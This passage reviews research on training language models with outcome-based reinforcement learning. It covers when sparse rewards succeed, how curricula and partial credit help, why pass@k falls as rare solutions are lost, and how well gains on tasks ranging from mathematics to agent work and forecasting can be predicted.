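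Sun and colleagues succeeded when they trained with partial credit first and then switched to all-or-nothing scoring. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

The model could have been learning from rare successes during the long plateau. Each step used 768 attempts, so a success rate of only 0.1% would have produced about 350 successes over those 450 steps. Partial credit apparently raised the success rate from practically zero to a level at which outcome reward could teach the solution, which partial credit alone had not done. As with sparse parity, the success rate alone would have been a poor guide to whether the run was about to work.

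Training on other puzzles could replace partial credit if those puzzles shared the right method. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model almost completely mastered the main family after practising matching other colour patterns, but not after practising treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. On a harder family, even partial credit failed, and no attempt passed every test at any point in training.

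A second experiment shows a similar limit. The same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls in six simple kinds of scene. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost no problems with qualitatively different behaviour, such as paths that repeat perfectly. Sun and colleagues argue that these problems require finding a new invariant, whereas combining two kinds of scene only requires merging two pieces of code.

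### A few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues combined outcome reward with a small number of worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or beyond the model's limit. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

They tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems. Compared with the base models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary outcome reward lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Unsolved cases fell only to 350, which implies that the trained models failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

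This isn't evidence about outcome reward alone, because the method also used the teacher's solutions. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of the choice of problems. The baseline also looks too low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already been trained extensively in reasoning, yet it solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts. Some of the apparent gains may therefore come from learning to finish or present an answer under the test conditions.

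The results for ordinary outcome reward also varied more than the average suggests. It raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME problems from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On MATH-500, it lowered pass@256 for a Llama model from 73.6% to 55.4%. In these results, outcome reward expanded a model's range in some cases but not in others.

### The multiplicative barrier

In the star task, the model learned a procedure on small problems and applied it to large ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how such practice can make a long task solvable without any early success on it. The accuracies of independent steps multiply, so success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. The paper calls this the multiplicative barrier. With five steps and 30% accuracy on each, the model succeeds about 0.24% of the time, and 128 attempts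 will usually all fail. If practice on single steps raises their accuracy to 70%, the success rate on the whole task rises to 17%.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four systems of unfamiliar notation. In one, the model combines two triples of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

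The base models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The training data contained no chains, so the models can't have learned to solve them by having whole solutions reinforced. The product of the step accuracies also correlated with success on whole chains (0.69 to 0.96). This correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because a model that improves in general will do better on both measures.

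Whether the trained models have a new ability depends partly on how we define ability. Wang and colleagues say they do, because a model that fails every one of many attempts lacks the ability for practical purposes. Judging by the individual steps, one could equally say that training only strengthened skills the models already had. Both descriptions fit the results, but the first matters more to a user who needs the whole task done.

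The mechanism requires every step to have a reasonable chance of success on its own. If four steps are right 99% of the time and the fifth is right once in a million attempts, more practice on the first four barely raises the chance of getting all five right. Finding the hidden set of a large parity in one guess is a step like the fifth. The barrier doesn't explain the 77.4% of problems that stayed below the one-in-eight mark.

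### How training loses solutions

The trained Llama and Gemma models got worse at some of the single operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models lost much less. Yuan and colleagues measured such losses on whole problems by sampling 256 attempts at each of 976 held-out problems before and during training. The base model solved 711 of them at least once and never solved the other 265.

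After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of those 265 problems at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are luck, because a problem with a success rate of 0.3% can easily produce no successes in one sample of 256 and one success in the next. Yuan and colleagues calculated how often luck would do this. If the success rate hasn't changed and the two samples contain $c$ successes in total, the probability that all of them fall in the second sample is

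$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

which is roughly $2^{-c}$. For one success it is 50%, and for five it is about 3%. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more successes, whereas 32 of the 152 losses had at least five successes before training. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for losses than for lasting gains.

Yuan and colleagues blame overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost always solve the problem at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable at something it could already do, but it also keeps narrowing the variety of the model's answers. Between the 5th and 20th training passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

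Zhou describes how a rare correct solution can disappear without ever being penalized. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and provide no learning signal for GRPO. Updates from other problems still change the same parameters. If those updates make the solution much rarer before the model samples it in training, outcome reward may never reinforce it.

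In three training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised pass@1 on a set of olympiad problems from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou attributes the fall to problems that the base model rarely solves, on which pass@256 dropped by 39 points. However, the detailed counts are inconsistent, with 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all problems, so the overall scores are more trustworthy than the breakdown.

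### Does the procedure cause the losses?

Zhou's method and that of Yuan and colleagues both reduced the losses, but in nearly opposite ways. Zhou's method samples eight attempts from the base model. If none succeeds, it stops training on that problem for reward and penalises any drift from the base model's answers. Pass@256 rose to 73.0%, above the base model's score, and pass@1 rose to 29.0%, above GRPO's. Yuan and colleagues concentrated their updates on problems the model rarely or never solved and skipped those it solved at least half the time. Pass@256 matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on three benchmarks and rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME.

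Both remedies worked, which suggests that unrestricted repetition causes much of the loss. One limits drift on hard problems, and the other stops training on easy ones. Stopping earlier also helped. In a single run by Zhou, the model had the same pass@1 at step 300 as at step 1,000, and its pass@256 was nearly two points higher at step 300. The losses therefore look like a result of common training procedures rather than an inevitable effect of outcome reward. But Yuan and colleagues ran each method only once, and both papers rely on models with about seven billion parameters.

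In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters, on mathematics without any human-written solutions. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The order matches the smaller experiment, in which the largest gain in solvable problems also came early.

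The early rise may partly reflect learning to finish and format an answer, since the reward included a mark for format. It's also unclear why pass@1024 levelled off instead of falling. A penalty for drifting from a reference policy may have protected rare solutions, although the training loosened it by replacing the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Gradually allowing longer responses and introducing harder problems may also have helped.

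Tang and colleagues also state that reinforcement learning can't teach a model a mathematical concept or proof technique that pretraining left out. They report no experiment that removes a concept from pretraining to see whether the model recovers it. The claim is also hard to make precise, because a new technique may consist of familiar steps in an untried order, and the experiments on chained operations show that training can enable a model to produce such sequences.

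### What reconciles the findings

The experiments disagree much less than the slogans about sharpening and expansion suggest. Training with outcome reward only on hard problems fails if almost no attempt succeeds, and several methods designed for that situation also failed. Outcome reward can work if something connects the hard problems to what the model can already do. In Manufactoria, that connection came from partial credit or from easier puzzles with a similar method. In the search task it came from smaller stars, and for chains of operations it came from practice on single operations.

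How much a model gains overall then depends on the training procedure. A long run on problems the model already solves can erase rare solutions faster than it adds new ones, so pass@256 falls even as the model learns. This explains how Yue and colleagues could find lower scores at large $k$ while other groups found newly solved problems.

Easier problems help only if they exercise the steps that the harder ones need. In the star task, training on two branches did not teach the model to search ten. In Manufactoria, the number-comparison puzzles were about as hard as the pattern-matching ones, but training on them did not help the model solve harder puzzles. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing practice problems.

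Pretraining mostly moves the limits rather than removing them. A network trained from random weights has to find a rule like parity through gradients that contain almost no information about it. A pretrained model can avoid that search if it can recall the rule, or derive it during an attempt by solving small cases or running code. The hardest rules for a pretrained model to learn are those it can neither recall nor derive, and whose easier cases don't share a method with the hard ones. Chomp on large boards may be an example.

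## Can one tell in advance what reinforcement learning will improve?

Outcome reward works when the base model already succeeds sometimes, or when easier problems lead up to the hard ones. So an obvious way to forecast a training run is to sample the base model beforehand and count its successes. Researchers have tested this and several other measurements since 2025. A model's average score after training is fairly predictable, but its gain on a particular problem is much harder to predict.

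### Pass@k before and after training

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during pretraining, and measured pass@k on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. Even after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%.

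The comparison covers a few closely related models, and more pretraining would raise both numbers, so it doesn't show that pass@k can rank unrelated models. Results from the earliest checkpoints were also unpredictable. Two runs started from the same 4-billion-token checkpoint and differed only in their random seed. One improved greatly on GSM8K, while the other barely gained at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32, even though their training rewards were nearly identical. The 18% comes from a favourable seed, though this dependence on the seed disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

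Bansal and colleagues also compared direct reinforcement learning with the usual order, in which the model is first fine-tuned to imitate worked solutions. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Direct reinforcement learning raised both. The researchers conclude that the sharpening effect comes from fine-tuning first. But from 10 billion tokens onwards, both methods reached similar scores on GSM8K, so fine-tuning may have produced the pass@32 gain before reinforcement learning began.

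A better starting score doesn't always bring a larger gain, either. On MATH, a four-billion-parameter model started higher than the smaller one but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain substantially.

### What zero successes can mean

Pass@k is least informative when every sample fails. Even 256 failures in a row fit, at 95% confidence, any success rate from zero to about 1.2%, and training would go very differently at different points in that range:

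| True success rate | Chance of 256 failures | Groups of eight needed, on average, to see a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 77% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 1,250 |
| 1 in a million | 99.97% | 125,000 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

Ordinary training can start learning a problem almost at once if the model already solves it in 1% of attempts, but it is practically hopeless if the model succeeds once in a million attempts. Ruling out a success rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures.

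Sampling many problems gives a tighter limit on the average success rate. If a model fails all 256 attempts at each of 100 problems, the 100 success rates can add up to at most about 1.2%, so they average at most 0.012%. A training run that makes eight attempts at each problem would produce, on average, less than one success in ten passes through the set. One of the problems could still have a success rate of 1%.

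Training logs have the same weakness. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model five times on 1,023 mathematics problems. Of the 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one run, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 samples per problem. The model also improved on problems that earlier work had labelled unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for those labelled learnable.

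Chakma and colleagues also calculated how reliably a few samples identify the problems that a model solves at most 10% of the time. If two independent tests each used eight samples per problem, only 63% of the problems selected in either test would be selected in both. Reaching 90% would take about 242 samples per problem, though this figure is extrapolated beyond the sample sizes they tested.

The limit on response length can also distort the comparison. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compared a base model with a trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B, on 1,000 problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the trained model led by 19.1 percentage points at pass@1, but the limit cut off 31% of the base model's responses and 12% of the trained model's. With about 32,000 tokens, which gave both models more room to finish, the lead fell to 7.6 points.

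### Testing the parts of a solution

If a model never completes a task, one can still test whether it can do the parts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring both. A primitive is a single operation that the solution needs. To test it, the examiner gives the model the correct intermediate result and names the operation to perform. A problem's primitive score is the accuracy on its weakest operation:

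$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x)$$

Here $q_j(x)$ is the model's accuracy on operation $j$. A path is a complete correct solution that the model produces without help. Qu measures access to such paths with pass@k, using the largest $k$ the budget allows.

Under this proposal, if both scores are high, reinforcement learning only has to make the model's existing solutions more frequent. If the model can do the parts of a task but not the whole, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't do some of the parts, it may need other training first.

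Qu tested this on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58214 gives 82145 and then 12145. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu first gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, some on single operations and some on 100 or 300 worked chains. Qu then trained each version for 150 GRPO updates, rewarding a solution only if all of it was correct, and ran this training three times with different seeds.

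The table shows pass@64 before reinforcement learning and the change in pass@1, on 150 problems outside the training set.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@64 | Pass@1 | Gemma-3-1B: pass@64 | Pass@1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B: pass@64 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0 → 0% | 0% | 0 → 0% | 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, 100 chains | 0% | 0 → 0% | 0% | 0 → 0% | 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, 300 chains | 3.3% | 0.3 → 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 9.3% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
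| F and G | 0% | 0 → 0% | 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, 100 chains | 18.0% | 6.4 → 45.2% | 63.3% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 7.3% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, 300 chains | 89.3% | 75.1 → 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 53.3% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

In 17 of the 18 cases, pass@64 correctly predicted whether a model would improve. All nine versions with at least one success improved, and eight of the nine without a success did not. Among the nine with a success, ranking by pass@64 before training gave almost the same order as ranking by pass@1 afterwards. Pass@64 did not predict which versions would improve most, because those that were best before training had little left to gain.

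The exception was Gemma trained on F and G separately. It failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet its pass@1 rose to 47.6%. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. If it solved each of those once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. A model with that rate would fail 9,600 attempts in a row about 64% of the time, so 9,600 attempts were too few to reliably detect a success rate high enough for training to work.

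The primitive score predicted much less. All three models trained on F and G separately could perform both operations almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The three models trained on F and 300 chains scored about zero on G by itself, yet all of them improved. They could apparently use G inside a chain but not when asked for it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that adding primitive scores to pass@k improves the predictions.

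These results also show that success on a chain isn't always the product of the accuracies of its steps. If it were, a model with perfect F and G would get nearly every chain right, but none of the three models produced a single correct chain on the test problems. They lacked the skill of continuing from one operation to the next, which a test of isolated operations can't detect.

### Which rarely solved problems improve?

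Reinforcement learning can either raise or lower a model's success rate on a problem it already solves some of the time. In an example from Yang, a base model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the released model ProRL-1.5B solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The difference was the same in each half of the samples, so it wasn't sampling luck.

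Yang's analysis suggests that the effect of training depends partly on how a model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and training squares each answer's probability before boosting the right one. If the other 90% is all on one wrong answer, squaring gives 0.01 for the right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one. If the 90% is split evenly among 90 wrong answers, their squared probabilities add up to only 0.009. The odds of success therefore differ by a factor of 90, even though the initial pass rate was the same. In the tested models, 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve fell to zero successes after training, usually because the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer.

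Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asked whether such outcomes are due to chance in a single training run. The study used two base models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 18 trained versions of them, most of which other groups had released. The main analysis covered competition problems that the base model solved 1 to 25 times in 256 samples. There were 156 such problems for the first model and 249 for the second.

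To find out how predictable the gains were, Duan split the runs on each base model into two halves and compared the average gain on each problem. If the halves correlate at $r$, the reliability $R$ of the average over all runs, and the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach with it, are

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \rho_{\max} = \sqrt{R}$$

For runs from independent groups, this ceiling was 0.89 for the first base model and 0.90 for the second. Different training methods therefore tend to improve performance on the same problems. A single run's gains are less predictable, because more than half of their variation was specific to that run.

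The table shows how well measurements made before training correlated with the average gain on problems for which a larger model had found a correct solution. The correlations were well below the ceiling.

| Measurement before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average likelihood of each token in a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
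| Likelihood of the whole correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Pass rate of a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All measurements combined | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best of these explained 30% of the predictable variation for the first model and 24% for the second. Labels for features such as a problem's topic, number of steps and need for a key insight explained only 2% for the first model. At least within competition mathematics, a list of problem types would have been almost useless for forecasting.

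Another group's trained version of the same base model predicted the gains of a new run better. The two sets of gains correlated at 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier measurements combined. A trained version shows how the base model responds to training, which may include settling on a plausible wrong answer, whereas a pass rate only measures performance before training.

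Part of this advantage is a statistical artefact. Both gains are calculated by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's pass rate, so if that estimate is too low by chance, both runs seem to improve on the problem. When Duan used separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. They were still higher than the correlations for the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate, which were 0.28 and 0.21.

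The study leaves out problems with no successful attempts, where a forecast would be most valuable. It also covers only a narrow range of pass rates, which makes the pass rate look like a weaker predictor than it would across all problems. The results are strong evidence that pass rates can't finely rank problems that are already hard, but the study doesn't test whether pass rates can separate learnable problems from unlearnable ones.

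### Extrapolating a training run

A developer who has already started training can use the early part of the run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the average pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of computing $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the level where the curve flattens, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. With $B = 2$, a run reaches 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

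They trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. Across three shorter runs, the estimates of $A$ varied by about 0.02.

The ceiling $A$ depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that were ahead early on had lower ceilings. So here too, a plateau may come from the training method.

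The forecast covers only one doubling of compute and predicts only average performance on held-out problems from the training collection. The fits also usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is irregular. A fitted curve can't predict a rise that hasn't begun to show in the scores. For example, a curve fitted to the long plateau in the Manufactoria puzzles would probably have predicted failure.

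Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tried to forecast a run from its pretraining. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct. Their formula is

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

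where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount of computing. The function $f$ gives the pass rate at $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in computing.

Chess models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. But pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, hardly changed during reinforcement learning in the larger chess models, so the formula predicts how reliably a model solves puzzles much better than it predicts the range of puzzles it can solve.

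Shen and colleagues used a straight line in $\log C$ because short runs can't show where an S-shaped curve will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model. The two were often nearly indistinguishable, so the early data did not show whether improvement would level off. When they extended training to 350 steps, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened out.

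### From small mathematics models to large agents

Forecasts of which problems training will fix don't carry over well from one model to another, even between small models. Duan's two base models improved on largely different problems, with a correlation of only 0.25, even though DeepSeek had made the first by fine-tuning the second. The models had very different response limits, which may explain some of the difference.

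Results in mathematics also do little to predict results in other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Forecasts of later scores were reliable in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do.

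There is little direct evidence on agents. Khatri and colleagues left training over many turns to future work. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that predicting how best to divide a training budget for agents requires counting tasks, environments and recorded attempts separately, because a single measure of the amount of data isn't enough. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that fitted curves were accurate in the game Craftax, where a program must act over many steps, but that no single log-linear law described the best use of computing throughout training.

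Sampling also takes much more compute for agents. If one attempt takes a million tokens, 256 attempts take 256 million. With only 16 attempts, all failures, the success rate could still be as high as 17%. At that rate, more than three in four groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and ordinary training could begin immediately. An agent's failure in a handful of attempts is therefore almost no evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach it the task.

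The broader finding that complete successes matter more than skill at isolated steps probably carries over to models of other sizes, because policy gradients depend on those successes at any size. The best predictor in Duan's study is harder to transfer because it needs an already trained version of the same base model, which a developer with a new model doesn't have. A short trial run could take its place if it includes the kinds of task the agent will face and lasts long enough for rare successes to appear.

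## What do these limits say about where agents will be strong or weak?

The theory supports a rough forecast by type of task, even if nobody can forecast which individual problems a training run will fix. Agents should improve quickly on tasks where someone can easily check the result, easier versions exist, and partial success raises the score. Fixing a bug in a program with good tests usually meets all these conditions. Choosing a research direction meets them poorly, because the result may take years to appear and nobody agrees on what an easier version would be. Agents should improve more slowly on such tasks, unless skills learned elsewhere carry over.

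### The verifier's rule

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a simpler forecast, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His law is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

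One of his examples is a packing problem for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Every valid packing can be scored by the size of its outer hexagon, so even a slightly smaller one gets a slightly better score.

The rule is often right, but it doesn't account for the base model. In Prakash and Buvanesh's search task, the same check applied to large and small star graphs, but the model learned the large ones only when its training included the right smaller ones. A model can therefore learn one task and fail to learn another that is just as easy to verify.

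Wei's ranking condition covers part of this. He notes that most benchmarks mark a solution only as right or wrong, and suggests averaging those marks over many examples to get a continuous reward. That works if a partly correct method passes more examples than a bad one, but not for a large hidden parity, where partly correct guesses average no better than chance.

His stronger claim is about what AI will solve by any means, so an agent that solves parity by running Gaussian elimination would satisfy it. Code-breaking is a harder case. Anyone can test a proposed key by decrypting a known message, and the right key exists, but if the cipher is secure, no efficient method will find it. One could exempt code-breaking from the claim as impossible to solve, but nobody knows beforehand whether many open problems deserve the same exemption.

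### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes the CRUX project, in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. One round of reviews can show a gap but not that it is growing, and reviewers also reject plenty of papers by people. The repeat rounds that the researchers plan should provide better evidence about the trend.

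METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

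This matches the forecast, but checkability may not be the only reason. Pretraining text also contains fewer worked examples of tasks that require judgment, and experts may grade more strictly than test suites do. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train some models with good checks and others with bad checks on the same kind of task.

Reports from inside OpenAI only partly fit the forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fits it, describing agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. The later OpenAI figures in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) fit it less well. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75%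 of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

Tests can check whether inference code is fast and gives correct output, so verifiability alone would lead us to expect better results. The failures could still fit the fuller forecast if inference code works only when many parts are right at once. But they could equally come from unfamiliar internal software, and a failure rate can't distinguish the two explanations.

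### What the successes of 2026 show

Low benchmark scores in 2026 were poor evidence of lasting limits. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small interactive games without instructions. When it launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

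AI made as much progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes how the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Proof checkers confirmed both results.

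Proof checkers are close to ideal verifiers, so these results support the part of the forecast about checking. They also show how much a system can do when one success is enough. If a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 10,000, then 30,000 attempts produce at least one with 95% probability, and the checker can identify it. A user who wants a correct answer the first time would find the same system almost useless. Success on a famous problem is therefore evidence of a high pass@k. The checker can also confirm each lemma of a long proof separately, so a system can build the proof in steps.

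These results come from whole systems that combine pretraining, reinforcement learning, search and tools. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by about 30 points because of the setup around the model. Measuring the contribution of outcome reward would require comparing the same base model with and without that training, using the same tools and number of attempts. The results therefore show that AI systems can do such things, but they neither confirm nor refute the theorems about gradient training, which concern one component under stated assumptions.

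### Writing a program instead of learning the rule

Tools are probably the main reason a limit on a network doesn't also limit an agent. Given 60 correctly labelled 50-bit strings and a Python interpreter, an agent can find the hidden set by Gaussian elimination, so the network doesn't have to learn it by gradient descent.

The program can also test whether the rule is a parity. There are 60 equations and only 50 unknowns, so if the labels were random, a set of positions that fits all 60 would exist only about once in a thousand times. A perfect fit is therefore good evidence of a parity. If the equations contradict each other, the agent looks for another rule.

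Outcome reward then only has to reinforce the habit of writing a program when guessing fails, which is much easier than teaching the rule. Pretraining text contains many programs that solve equations and search for moves in games, so the habit probably appears in some attempts from the start, and it helps on many kinds of task.

Some limits remain, such as those on learning pseudorandom functions and long parities when some labels are wrong. The agent also has to think of the right family of rules and have data it can compute with. A program that solves for a parity fails if the labels follow another kind of rule. A salesperson's sense of when a customer is about to leave may depend on an equally complex rule, but the agent has no list of labelled strings for it and can't flip one bit to see what changes.

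### Late and noisy results

Much valuable work gets its verdict late, and luck plays a part in it. Forecasting is the best-studied example. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that poses questions about the next day's events every evening at 20:00, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. An agent searches the web and submits a probability. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up what happened, rewards the stored attempts and updates the model. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

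A day's delay evidently does little harm when the system keeps about 500 questions a day. A year's delay would do more harm because each cycle of attempt and correction would take a year, and by then the model that produced the stored attempts would be outdated.

Noise is harder to get around. Suppose the reward for a forecast $p$ is

$$r = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, an honest probability earns the most. But take an event with a true chance of 30% and two attempts, one forecasting 30% and the other 60%. If the event doesn't happen, they earn 0.91 and 0.64. If it does, they earn 0.51 and 0.84, and training pushes the model towards the worse forecast. This will happen on three such questions in ten. More attempts at the same question don't help, because they all share its one outcome.

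Only more questions help, and the number needed depends on the size of the error. It takes about 37 questions of this sort for the average reward for forecasting 30% to exceed that for forecasting 60% by two standard errors, and more than 1,300 if the forecasts are 30% and 35%. Noisy outcomes can therefore correct a large, habitual error such as overconfidence fairly soon, but learning fine distinctions takes far more data.

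*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look much like this. The study used 2,113 questions with known outcomes from the prediction market Polymarket, and filtered out web pages published after each question's cutoff date. The agent could take up to ten turns to search, read pages and pull data before submitting a forecast. After one pass of GRPO, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, it made fewer searches, and it submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%.

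The table shows accuracy as average squared error, where lower is better. It gives the error on 265 later questions, and on the 104 of them where the market price was between 30% and 70%.

| Forecaster | All questions | Uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

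Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their 35-billion-parameter agent beat every frontier model they tested, at about 5% of the cost. Its lead over Opus is too small to mean much on 265 questions. More importantly, every model in the comparison did worse than it would have by answering 50% to every question. The models were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't see the market price, but the experiment is still much stronger evidence that outcome reward improves discipline and calibration than that it improves skill at predicting which events will happen.

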